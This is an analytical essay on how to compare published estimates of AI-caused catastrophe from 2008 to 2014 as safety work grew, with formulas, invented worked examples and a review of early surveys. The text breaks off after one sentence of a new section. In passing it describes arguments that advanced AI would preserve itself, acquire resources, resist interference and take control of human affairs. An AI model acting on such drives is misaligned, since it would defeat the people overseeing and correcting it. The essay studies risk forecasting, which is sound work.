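# Comparing AI catastrophe estimates from different years when the amount of safety work has changed

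## What an estimate of AI catastrophe assumes about safety work

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Researchers and forecasters have published such estimates since at least 2008, often for a fixed period such as "by 2100". The informal name for the probability is "p(doom)". According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists (a largely online community interested in reasoning under uncertainty) and became widely known after researchers signed an open letter about AI in 2023. The estimates cited in the essay range from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to around 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and roughly 95–100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of the danger.

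Safety effort is the work, money, rules and institutions meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. It includes technical research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend), safety teams inside AI companies, government institutes that test models, and laws. Very little of this existed in 2008 and a good deal exists in 2026, so two people who each gave an estimate of 10%, one in 2008 and one today, may be assuming different amounts of safety effort. They may also disagree, without noticing, about whether the estimate should account for safety work that nobody has done yet. An estimate's safety baseline is the level or path of safety effort that the forecaster takes for granted, and forecasters often don't state it.

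### The event and the probability

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing well. Extinction is one of the paper's four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but stagnates permanently before reaching mature technology, reaches it in a form flawed beyond repair, or reaches it in good shape and later ruins its prospects.

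Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why defining catastrophe by extinction alone, though simpler, is too narrow. People who study these risks worry just as much about some outcomes with survivors, such as an oppressive regime that advanced technology keeps in power over the whole world forever, or a war that leaves a small population at subsistence level and from which technological civilisation never recovers. She also points out that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if a successor, possibly an artificial one, replaced us and had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter.

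An estimate of AI catastrophe can change a lot depending on which event it covers. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, recalls people whose p(doom) of, say, 45% seemed to go with a 20% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of an AI takeover. A listener who took "doom" to mean "everyone dies" would think such a person put the chance of extinction at 45%, more than double their actual estimate.

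The probability of an AI catastrophe is a degree of belief. It can't be calculated from how often such catastrophes have happened, so Bostrom uses the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence now available. This means an estimate can change even if the danger hasn't, because the forecaster learned something or thought harder about what she already knew.

Aird (2020), who collected the published figures in *Database of existential risk estimates*, lists several reasons to distrust them. Many are quick guesses, the people who give them tend to have been worried already, and there is little evidence that anyone forecasts well over such long ranges. Aird also notes that it is often hard to tell what someone is estimating, and suggests in the comments on the post that this might be the problem to fix first. It is the most serious of these problems when comparing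 years, because guesswork makes the difference between two estimates noisier, but the difference has no meaning if the estimates are about different things.

### Three ways to treat future safety work

An all-things-considered estimate is the probability that catastrophe actually happens, with expected changes in safety effort included. To reach one, a forecaster thinks through the ways in which effort might develop, judges the risk on each, and weights each by how likely it is:

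P(C) = Σ P(e) · P(C|e)

Here C is catastrophe and e is one path that safety effort could take, such as "stays small until 2040" or "grows a hundredfold by 2030". P(e) is the probability of that path, P(C|e) is the probability of catastrophe given that path, and Σ means the sum over all paths. The paths must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities sum to 100%.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) does the same kind of calculation with a different condition. Suppose somebody is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. To be consistent with those beliefs, her overall probability of doom must be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

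Suppose a forecaster thinks about safety effort in this way. (Her numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) In 2014, when effort is low, she sees two possible paths. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if effort stays low and 10% if it becomes high. She gives each path a 50% chance, so her all-things-considered estimate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%.

A frozen-effort estimate is the probability of catastrophe if safety effort stayed at its level on the day of the estimate. People also call this "business as usual". Effort is low in 2014, so her frozen-effort estimate that year is 30%. The ten points between 30% and 20% show how much she is counting on work that nobody has yet done. (A forecaster who expected safety effort to shrink would have the gap the other way round, with the frozen-effort figure below the all-things-considered one.)

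A frozen-effort estimate assumes that safety effort stays at its level when the forecaster makes the estimate, so an estimate made in 2014 assumes a different level from one made in 2026. A fixed-year estimate is the probability of catastrophe if safety effort stayed at the level of one named year, whenever the forecaster makes the estimate. In 2014, a fixed-year estimate for 2014 is the same as a frozen-effort estimate. In 2026, it is a strange question, because the forecaster must imagine the AI systems of 2026 and later with only the small safety field of 2014 working to make them safe.

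"All-things-considered" has other uses, which can mislead readers comparing sources. Bostrom uses it for a probability that allows for possible mistakes in the risk analysis itself. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (Liam Robins, 2026) recounts an earlier calculation that lowered an "inside view" of around 37.5% to an all-things-considered 3.38% by correcting for biases and for factors outside the model. Neither adjustment concerns future safety effort, so an estimate that includes both can still be a frozen-effort number.

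One person's estimates of AI risk can vary widely with the amount of safety work they assume. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) puts the risk at perhaps 90% or higher for a superintelligence (an AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field) that arrived before anyone had done any alignment work. He guesses 50% for one created in 2022, after the limited work done in earlier years. For the century as a whole, he adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 10%, which takes into account how Ord expects humanity to respond.

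These three estimates assume different amounts of safety work, from none to the expected amount, but that isn't the only reason they differ. McAleese's 50% assumes that superintelligence exists, while Ord's 10% also covers the chance that nobody builds it this century, so safety work can't account for the whole drop between them. McAleese also calls his 50% very uncertain, and he arrived at it largely by looking for a number between the other two.

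McAleese's 50% assumes that superintelligence arrives today, so no further safety research gets done. A frozen-effort estimate differs because researchers would keep working at the current yearly rate and their results would accumulate. He guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point on average, which would bring 50% down to 30% for a superintelligence that arrived in 2042. Part of that average may come from growth in the field, so constant effort might lower the risk by less. Even so, on his figures, two people who both say "given today's safety work" could differ by as much as twenty points if one assumes that research stops today and the other assumes that it continues at today's rate.

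A level of safety effort also needs a unit. Counts of safety staff often use full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. A hundred FTE is the same amount of work in 2026 as in 2014, but it is a much smaller share of the AI industry, which has grown many times over.

Frozen-effort numbers seem worth giving even though the world they describe will almost certainly not happen. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* argues that people should at least separate p(doom) "under present conditions using present techniques" from the all-things-considered figure, because how hard the problem is and how competently humanity will handle it are different questions. A commenter replied that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number may drastically overstate the risk, and that readers will keep mistaking it for a prediction. The commenter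 is right about the danger of confusion, but that seems to be a reason to label the number clearly rather than drop it. A person who gives only an all-things-considered 20% might believe that the problem is easy, or that it is terribly hard but governments will respond well, and these beliefs call for quite different behaviour from governments.

### Splitting a change in two

By 2026, safety effort has become high, and the invented forecaster expects it to stay high. Watching AI develop for twelve years has also made her more pessimistic about the problem itself. She now puts the risk at 50% if effort is low and 20% if it is high.

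| The invented forecaster's figures | 2014 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if effort is low (the 2014 level) | 30% | 50% |
| Risk if effort is high (the 2026 level) | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that effort is high from then on | 50% | 100% |
| Frozen-effort estimate | 30% | 20% |
| All-things-considered estimate | 20% | 20% |
| Fixed-year estimate, 2014 effort | 30% | 50% |

The forecaster's estimates are consistent with each other, but a journalist could accurately report that the risk has fallen by a third on the frozen-effort series, stayed the same on the all-things-considered series, or risen by two thirds at 2014 effort.

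The change in a frozen-effort series divides into two parts. Write P₁ for the forecaster's probabilities at the earlier date and P₂ for her probabilities at the later one, with E₁ and E₂ for the levels of effort on those dates. Then:

P₂(C|E₂) − P₁(C|E₁) = [P₂(C|E₂) − P₂(C|E₁)] + [P₂(C|E₁) − P₁(C|E₁)]

The first bracket on the right is the baseline shift, which comes from the change in assumed effort. The second is the belief change, which comes from a new view of the risk at the same level of effort. For the invented forecaster, the baseline shift is 20% − 50% = −30 points and the belief change is 50% − 30% = +20 points. They add up to the ten-point fall in her frozen-effort series.

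Both brackets contain the fixed-year estimate, P₂(C|E₁), which is the probability of catastrophe she would give in 2026 assuming the safety effort of 2014. This term cancels in the sum, so the equation holds whatever its value, and the two published numbers alone can't show how much of the change comes from each bracket. A fall from 30% to 20% could combine a baseline shift of −30 points with a belief change of +20. If her view of the problem never moved, the baseline shift is −10 and the belief change is 0. If she thinks that twelve years of safety work achieved nothing and that the problem was easier than she had feared, the baseline shift is 0 and the belief change is −10. Distinguishing these cases requires the missing fixed-year estimate.

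The division also depends on a convention about which year's beliefs to use when measuring the effect of the extra effort. The equation above uses the forecaster's 2026 beliefs. Under her 2014 beliefs, going from low to high effort takes the risk from 30% to 10%, so the baseline shift would be −20 points and the belief change, now measured at high effort, would be +10. The total is still a ten-point fall, and each part has the same direction in this case, but the sizes differ. A claim that safety work "cut the risk by thirty points" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker gives the date of the beliefs used.

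Climate and budget forecasters have divided up revisions like this for years. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (UNEP, 2025) projected up to 2.8°C of warming under current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier. It attributed two thirds of the drop to updated policy projections and new national pledges, and the rest to changes in method. Without this breakdown, readers might have credited governments with the whole drop. The part due to policies and pledges resembles a baseline shift, and the part due to method resembles a belief change.

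In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office, or CBO (2026), projects the federal budget on the assumption that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, which is about the closest thing in public finance to a frozen-effort estimate. Its projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 rose by $1.4 trillion in a year. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, in *National Debt Outlook Gets Worse as Interest Costs Exceed $1 Trillion Annually*, reports that legislative changes added $3.4 trillion, economic changes added $0.7 trillion and technical changes subtracted $2.7 trillion. Most of the technical reduction was revenue from new tariffs. Tariffs are a policy, but the CBO classifies their revenue as a technical change, so a reader who counted only legislative changes as policy would badly misjudge the effect of government decisions.

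Suppose a safety team finds a training method that makes models reliably honest, and a forecaster lowers their estimate of catastrophe as a result. The reduction could count as baseline shift, because safety work produced the method. But the discovery also shows that the problem was easier than people had thought, so even the 2014 level of safety work might have solved it in time, and that part of the reduction is belief change. No rule determines how much of the reduction belongs to each category, so anyone who divides it has to make a judgment and should explain how they made it.

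### When effort grows as expected

The two kinds of estimate should respond differently to growth in safety effort. Suppose the hypothetical forecaster had been certain in 2014 that effort would become high. Her all-things-considered estimate would have been 10% from the start, because she gave the low-effort path no weight. It should have stayed at 10% when effort grew, because she had already accounted for that growth.

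If she had thought high effort unlikely, her estimate should have dropped when effort turned out to be high. The table shows the result for several probabilities she might have given to high effort. It assumes that her 2014 views of the risk (30% at low effort, 10% at high) stay the same, that effort turns out high, and that she learns nothing else.

| Chance she gave to high effort in 2014 | All-things-considered, 2014 | All-things-considered, after effort turns out high | Change | Frozen-effort series |
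|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 10% | −18 points | 30% → 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | −10 points | 30% → 10% |
| 90% | 12% | 10% | −2 points | 30% → 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | none | 30% → 10% |

The all-things-considered estimate changes only to the extent that the growth in safety work was unexpected. The frozen-effort estimate falls by the full twenty points in every row, because it assumes that effort stays at its level on the day of the estimate. If effort helps and nobody learns anything else, frozen-effort estimates should fall as the field grows, so a steady decline in them doesn't show that anyone has become more optimistic about the problem.

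Carlsmith sets out at length the general rule behind this. The estimate a person gives today must equal the average of the estimates she expects to give later, weighted by how likely each is. If she expects on average to be at 10% next year, she should not be at 20% now. The rule constrains only the average, so her estimate can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other, though people often think the rule forbids this. In Carlsmith's example, a person at 42% has an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%. A rise is much more likely, but the possible fall is large enough to balance it exactly. Similarly, in the third row of the table, the forecaster at 12% has a 90% chance of falling to 10% and a 10% chance of rising to 30% because effort fails to grow. A small downward drift is therefore coherent when the safety field grows roughly as everyone expected.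 A large one needs another explanation: the growth exceeded her expectations, she learned something about the risk, or she was giving frozen-effort estimates all along.

The rule also limits how strongly a person can expect to become more alarmed later. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. A forecaster at 20% can allow at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 40%, whatever she expects governments and companies to do. The rule doesn't apply between different groups of people, so if one group of respondents says 20% in one year and a different group says 10% some years later, neither has broken it, and the difference may have nothing to do with surprise.

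The rule explains why the invented forecaster's all-things-considered estimate stayed flat. In 2014 she gave high effort only a 50% chance, so its arrival alone should have lowered her estimate from 20% to 10%. But she also came to think the problem was harder, which raised her estimate of the risk at high effort from 10% to 20%. The two changes cancelled out. The estimate of a forecaster who had learned nothing in twelve years would also have stayed flat if effort had gone exactly as she expected.

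Governments and companies may spend more on safety because something has frightened them. Growth in effort is then partly evidence that the danger is greater, so P(C|e) for a high-effort path should be higher than it would be if the same spending had happened without a scare. Unexpected growth could therefore leave an all-things-considered estimate unchanged, or even raise it, although every extra dollar did some good.

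## 2008 to 2014: the early estimates and the safety work that existed then

The first published percentages for AI catastrophe come from years when hardly anybody was working to prevent one. The people who collected these estimates almost never asked respondents what safety work they were assuming, so readers have to infer it from the wording of the questions and from remarks that a few respondents added. If the group of conference-goers who gave 5% in 2008 were assuming no safety effort, comparing their figure with later ones might show what nearly two decades of effort have achieved.

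### The safety field before 2015

According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford that Bostrom directed, followed in 2005. Until 2006, the official purpose of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, so it didn't begin as a safety organisation in today's sense. It turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI afterwards.

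Most of the safety work was conceptual. In 2008 Yudkowsky published a book chapter on AI as a factor in global risk, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a paper arguing that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to preserve itself and acquire resources. Nobody could test such claims on an AI system remotely like the ones the two writers described.

Five years later, the work was still small enough for a few people to list in conversation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later became one of the field's main funders, recorded such a discussion in *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). When its representative asked who at MIRI was doing what, Yudkowsky replied that he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, maybe on Facebook for the first draft. Three colleagues ran the administration and the workshops, and another researcher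 was developing some mathematics that had come out of a workshop the previous November.

Funding is easiest to trace for 2014, through *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) by AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI. FHI and MIRI did almost all AI safety work that year and each spent roughly half of the $1.75 million total. FHI worked mostly on broad strategic questions. MIRI followed a fairly narrow technical agenda with little emphasis on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems.

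That figure covers only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It leaves out policy work on near-term AI, and work on software verification, auditing or transparency done for other reasons. A forecaster in 2014 who counted all that as safety effort would have seen a much bigger field. Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much work was done. By AI Impacts' method, a researcher who moved from a lightly funded non-profit to the AI company OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, without necessarily getting more done. So $1.75 million in 2014 probably bought more work than the same sum a few years later.

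AI Impacts counts no paid safety work inside companies before 2015, when it says industry researchers began to get involved. Even at the end of 2016, it estimated that Google DeepMind had only three or four full-time equivalents working on technical safety, most of them newly arrived. These numbers are rough, drawn from conversations and hiring anecdotes, and would miss an employee who thought about the danger from AI in spare moments. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was already answering questions about the danger in public in 2011.

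Governments got involved later still. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch of the British and American AI safety institutes to 2023. A few non-profits opened before 2015, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2013 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014, but they accounted for almost none of the 2014 spending.

A frozen-effort estimate from these years would therefore describe an odd future in which two small institutes, with under $2 million a year between them, remain nearly the whole safety field until 2100 or until advanced AI arrives. Some forecasters may have pictured that future, while others may have assumed that people would take the problem seriously in time.

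### The questions and the answers

Experts gave opinions on the danger long before 2008, though not as percentages. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

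Aird (2020) lists unconditional estimates separately from those that assume something else, such as the arrival of advanced AI, has already happened. The oldest unconditional AI estimate on the list comes from an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answer was 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause.

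The median chance of an AI disaster that killed at least a billion people was also 5%, so respondents seem to have thought that an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. By contrast, the medians for engineered pandemics were 10% for at least a billion deaths and 2% for extinction, and those for nuclear wars were 10% and 1%.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results cautiously. They left blank answers out of the medians, although some blanks may have meant zero, in which case the true medians are lower. They don't give the number of respondents. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to be more worried about them than most people. A note in a review by Beard and colleagues describes these predictions as having no time frame. Aird thinks this is a mistake, and he seems to be right, since the report's opening paragraph gives the date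 2100.

The other large survey of the period covered only AI. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people and received 170 replies. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as ...". They told respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents put 18% on the worst outcome and another 13% on "on balance bad".

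The average conceals a large disagreement between the four groups in the survey.

| Group in Müller and Bostrom's survey | Replies | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
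| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, and the people at those conferences were committed to building it. They sent more replies than any other group and gave the highest estimate. Weighting the four groups equally would lower the average from 18% to 14%. The survey's organisers also ran the conferences that the first two groups attended, so those respondents knew whom they were answering. Some people refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

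Readers can easily attach the wrong year to these results. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) went onto a preprint server in August 2025, where it looks like new work. Its respondents answered at least a year and a half before anyone counted $1.75 million, but someone who took its 18% for a 2025 estimate would assume they had seen company safety teams, government institutes and the first AI laws. Astral Codex Ten (2021), a blog that often covers AI risk, had the date about right but described 550 people as surveyed. It then gave a result of 5% from a 2016–17 survey. Different people answered that survey, so the drop from about 20% among philosophers of AI, or about 7% among technical researchers, to 5% a few years later does not by itself show that safety work had helped.

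In 2011, Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, began emailing questions to academics and AI researchers and publishing their replies. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees and concludes that most found extinction from human-level AI implausible. Kruel usually asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", which he defined as AGI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". A later version of the question, in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, adds a 100-year horizon.

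Most of the answers were low. The computer scientist Tim Finin said 0.1%, and Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%. Pat Hayes said zero and called the idea ludicrous. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought we would escape extinction only if the robots in control decided to keep some of us around. Pei Wang didn't think it made much sense to talk about a probability.

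Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, was one of the few to show his working. He thought that extinction was quite likely if five things were all true of a human-level AI, and he gave each a rough probability:

- it has long-term goals of its own (10%)
- nobody has socialised it (10%)
- it works out how to use spare computing power on the internet (90%)
- it has a goal that is very bad for humans (50%)
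- it has no equally capable peers (10%)

The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045, or 0.045%, which Demski raised to about 0.1% to allow for scenarios he had left out. The amount of safety research isn't on the list, although it could affect at least two of the items. Demski said the result was much lower than his earlier estimates, and he worried that he had reached it by looking for factors that would make the number smaller.

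Legg was far less confident. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. When asked for the probability of extinction from badly done AI, he said it depended heavily on definitions. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

The highest risk estimates of the period came from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, in a 2014 interview. He first put humanity's chance of surviving AI at two in three, then adjusted it to 50% for an AI that was "actually superintelligent" and 60% for AI in general, and said the number fluctuated a lot. Aird, who transcribed the estimates, records them as a 33%, 40% or 50% chance that humanity would not survive. He couldn't tell whether Armstrong meant extinction or existential catastrophe more broadly.

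### Whether the numbers assume that effort stays small

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, examine how people arrive at estimates like these. In a footnote, they take a source to assume roughly "business as usual" unless it states otherwise, with people about as committed to reducing the risk as they were on the day of the estimate. By this rule, the 5% from 2008 and the 18% from 2012–13 are both frozen-effort estimates, and they describe a world with almost none of today's safety effort.

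Rowe and Beard adopt this convenient rule as a working assumption for a paper about methods, and don't claim to have found out what forecasters had in mind. The meaning of constant commitment is also unclear. A government might care as much about AI in 2040 as it did in 2008 and still spend a thousand times more because the danger had become immediate. If commitment means willingness to respond to a visible threat, effort can grow enormously while commitment stays constant.

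A better argument for the frozen-effort reading starts from what forecasters could see. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability q to safety effort growing, and puts the risk at r₁ if it stays small and r₂ if it grows. Then:

frozen-effort estimate − all-things-considered estimate = q × (r₁ − r₂)

If q is close to zero, the two estimates are almost the same, and it doesn't matter which one a forecaster was asked for. A forecaster in 2008 would have seen two tiny institutes working on safety, one of which had recently been trying to build dangerous AI itself, and would naturally have expected little to change. If so, the early numbers are close to frozen-effort estimates even if every respondent meant to predict what would really happen.

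How much weight this deserves depends on q, and there are reasons to doubt that q was close to zero. Many of the 2008 respondents were attending a conference about preventing catastrophes, presumably because they thought prevention could work, and their horizon was 92 years away. In the later survey, the median respondent gave human-level machines an even chance of existing by 2040, which left almost three decades for safety work to begin. Respondents to either survey could have expected such work even if they couldn't name an organisation preparing to do it.

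One of Kruel's interviewees, the computer scientist David Plaisted, wrote that people would be so concerned about the misuse of intelligent computers that they would take safeguards to prevent it. Hayes was also reassuring, but because he thought the idea of extinction by AI was ludicrous. His estimate of zero would presumably have been the same in a world that did no safety work. Plaisted's confidence depended on people doing some, so his answer should not be read as an estimate of low risk given the effort of 2011.

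Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best evidence that people at the time considered what the risk would be without safety work. Its chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" argues that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that great intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal would give an AI reasons to acquire resources and resist interference. Together, these claims make existential catastrophe a plausible default. The next chapter covers ways of controlling such a system, so the default is what happens if nobody finds and applies an adequate method of control.

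This is close to a frozen-effort estimate, but the condition is harsher because it excludes any success FHI and MIRI might have had by continuing at their 2014 rate, and it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence. The chapter gives no percentage, so it can't serve as a 2014 data point. Müller and Bostrom told the people they surveyed that the results would appear in the book, but most respondents answered more than a year before it was published, so it would be a stretch to apply the chapter's condition to their answers.

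The case against the frozen-effort reading rests mostly on the literal wording of the questions. The 2008 respondents gave their best guess at the chance that there "will be" disasters before 2100, and a best guess has to include any response to AI that the respondent expects from the world. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had to assume that human-level machines would exist, but they then divided 100% among all the possible outcomes, including an "extremely good" one that the world might reach by preparing well. Their answers also look like all-things-considered estimates, given the arrival of advanced AI.

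Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", but only for the question about when advanced AI would arrive, not the one about its effects. Even if the instruction had covered both, it might not have held safety effort constant, since continued scientific activity might well include more safety research. Kruel asked his interviewees to assume beneficial political and economic development and no global catastrophe when forecasting human-level AI. AI Impacts describes these forecasts as "assuming business as usual", which could also be misread as an assumption of constant safety effort, though Kruel's condition was about timing and has little to do with safety effort.

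Müller and Bostrom's purpose gives the frozen-effort reading little support. They conclude that superintelligence may well arrive within decades and turn out badly, and that this is reason enough to research its impact "before it is too late". Their argument for more research is simplest if the 18% leaves that research out, but an 18% that already included some expected research would also be alarming and could support the same conclusion. Their reasons for running the survey are also poor evidence of what the 170 respondents assumed when they filled it in.

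The 2008 survey asked respondents what they would recommend to policymakers. On AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement, their suggestions ranged from not funding the technologies at all to deliberate crash programmes, which were meant to put the technologies in the right hands, ensure that people understood the risks, and allow the technologies to be used against other catastrophes. So respondents had considered that governments might act, and some wanted action on a much larger scale than anything that existed then.

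These recommendations suggest that forecasters could imagine more safety effort, but they don't show how much effort the forecasters expected, because people often recommend things they don't expect to happen. Somebody who called for a crash programme may have thought it had a 2% chance of being funded, in which case that prospect would have barely affected the 5% median. Respondents also disagreed about which policies would help. Supporters of a crash programme to build AI safely would see it as safety effort, while people who would rather not fund AI at all would think it brought the danger closer.

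### What Kruel's other questions reveal

Kruel's question about extinction doesn't fit either reading neatly, because it holds constant the result of safety work and says nothing about the amount. Write X for extinction and B for the creation of a self-modifying AGI that nobody has proved safe. Leaving aside any risk from AI outside that description, and supposing that a provably safe AGI really is safe, the overall risk is:

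P(X) = P(B) × P(X|B)

Kruel asked only for P(X|B). Safety work could reduce the overall risk by lowering P(B), if researchers learned to prove that an AGI was safe and developers used the proofs, but answers to his question would not reflect this. Safety work could also lower P(X|B), through testing, better training methods, monitoring or laws that make an unproven system less dangerous. Interviewees could account for this in their answers, but they had to decide for themselves how much of it to assume.

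The distinction matters a good deal for comparisons with the present, because hardly any safety work since 2014 has aimed at proof. When a company tests a model before release, for example, that does not make the model provably safe. Nearly all of today's safety work therefore falls within Kruel's condition, and his interviewees may or may not have allowed for such work in their estimates. Demski noticed a different problem with the definition. Taken literally, it covers self-modifying programs that already existed and had done little harm, so he answered as if Kruel had also specified human-level ability.

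Kruel also asked two questions that look more promising. In Legg's version of the interview, Kruel asked how much money was "currently required" to reduce the risks, and how the current level of awareness of them compared with the ideal. The answers show whether an interviewee thought present effort was adequate, but not how much effort they expected in future. Legg in effect answered "much more" to the first and "too low" to the second, which he could have done whether he expected things to improve, get worse or stay the same.

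Demski wrote that almost no one was working on safety, yet he wanted only moderately more of the AI budget to go to it and thought that awareness among researchers was about right. He saw that the baseline was low and wasn't very troubled by it. But we can't tell from his answers how much safety work he expected there to be in 2027, the year by which he gave human-level AI even odds.

Legg volunteered a forecast anyway. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, and that this would change as AI progressed and people started to take the prospect of human-level AI within their lifetimes more seriously. Until then, he said, serious study of the risks would remain fringe. He clearly did not expect effort to stay at its 2011 level, but his range of 5% to 50% is so wide that any allowance he made for the growth would be undetectable.

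He also warned that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. So he expected attention to the problem to grow, and thought this could either lower or raise the risk. For a forecaster who thinks this way, r₂ might be no lower than r₁, and the all-things-considered estimate could equal or exceed the frozen-effort one.

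Kruel did state a baseline in one question. When he asked interviewees which existential risk worried them most, an explanatory note told them to answer "under the condition that nothing is done to mitigate the risk". Legg put AI first, with an engineered pathogen close behind, and Demski named another world war. The question about the probability of extinction had no such note. Kruel seems to have known how to exclude mitigation when he wanted to, which makes it harder to argue that he assumed the same condition there without stating it. Unfortunately, the question with the clear baseline asked for a ranking, not a probability.

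Armstrong's figures are the hardest to interpret. He spoke of humanity's chance of surviving AI, which sounds like a prediction of what will happen. His 50% for an "actually superintelligent" AI also sounds conditional on somebody building one. Aird's notes on the interview record no assumption about future safety work. Armstrong worked at one of the two institutes that did nearly all the safety work at the time, so he knew as well as anyone how much there was. That doesn't show he assumed the amount would stay the same.

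| Source | The reading its wording fits best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 survey | All-things-considered | How much growth in effort respondents expected |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 survey | All-things-considered, given that human-level AI exists | When it arrives, and how much safety work comes first |
| Kruel's question on extinction | Neither; it assumes an AGI that nobody has proved safe | Every safety measure that falls short of proof |
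| Legg's answer to Kruel | Neither, for the same reason | How far growing concern would lower or raise his range |
| Armstrong's 2014 interview, in Aird | Weakly, all-things-considered | Whether he assumed superintelligence, and any level of effort |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Catastrophe if nobody applies an adequate method of control | Any probability |

None of the numerical estimates is worded to assume constant safety effort. Reading them that way relies on Rowe and Beard's convention and on a guess about what forecasters expected. That guess may be correct for many forecasters, but it is weaker evidence than the questions they answered.

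### Using the early figures anyway

Suppose the 2008 median of 5% is an all-things-considered estimate, and that each respondent expected safety effort to grow or stay level and thought more of it would make catastrophe less likely. Each person's frozen-effort estimate would then have been at least as high as the number they gave, so the median frozen-effort estimate would have been at least 5%. A more specific figure requires assumptions about q and about how effective safety work is, neither of which the survey measured.

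Even this modest result might not hold, because respondents who shared Legg's worry about an arms race might have thought that more concern would bring more danger. Others may have regarded a crash programme as a disaster and given higher estimates because they feared such a programme.

The early figures also show how much estimates can vary when safety effort hardly changes. The safety field was very small in 2008 and only slightly larger in 2014. Over the same years, published estimates ranged from Hayes's zero to Armstrong's 50%. Within a single survey, the average for AGI conference-goers was four times that of the Greek researchers, though the same two institutes were doing safety work when both groups answered. Differences in who answered and what they had to assume were enough to produce gaps of tens of percentage points.

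In a 2014 interview, Armstrong gave an estimate of 33–50%. A year later, he and Dennis Pamlin published a report that, according to Aird, put the chance of "infinite impact" from AI over the next 100 years at 0–10%. By infinite impact they meant the end of all human life, or a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Safety spending had risen by about a million and a half dollars in the meantime, far too little to explain the difference. More likely explanations are that the report covered only one century, didn't assume superintelligence, and had a second author.

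## 2015 to 2019: the field grows and some researchers state their baseline

The safety field grew quickly after 2014, and by 2019 some researchers were explaining what their estimates assumed about safety work. Several did so in interviews with AI Impacts, which had also published the 2014 spending figure. Their answers show a complication that the earlier estimates were too vague to show, which is that a forecaster can leave out one group's safety work and still count on everyone else's.

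### Money and teams

Sebastian Farquhar compiled the spending figures in February 2017, in a guest post for AI Impacts.

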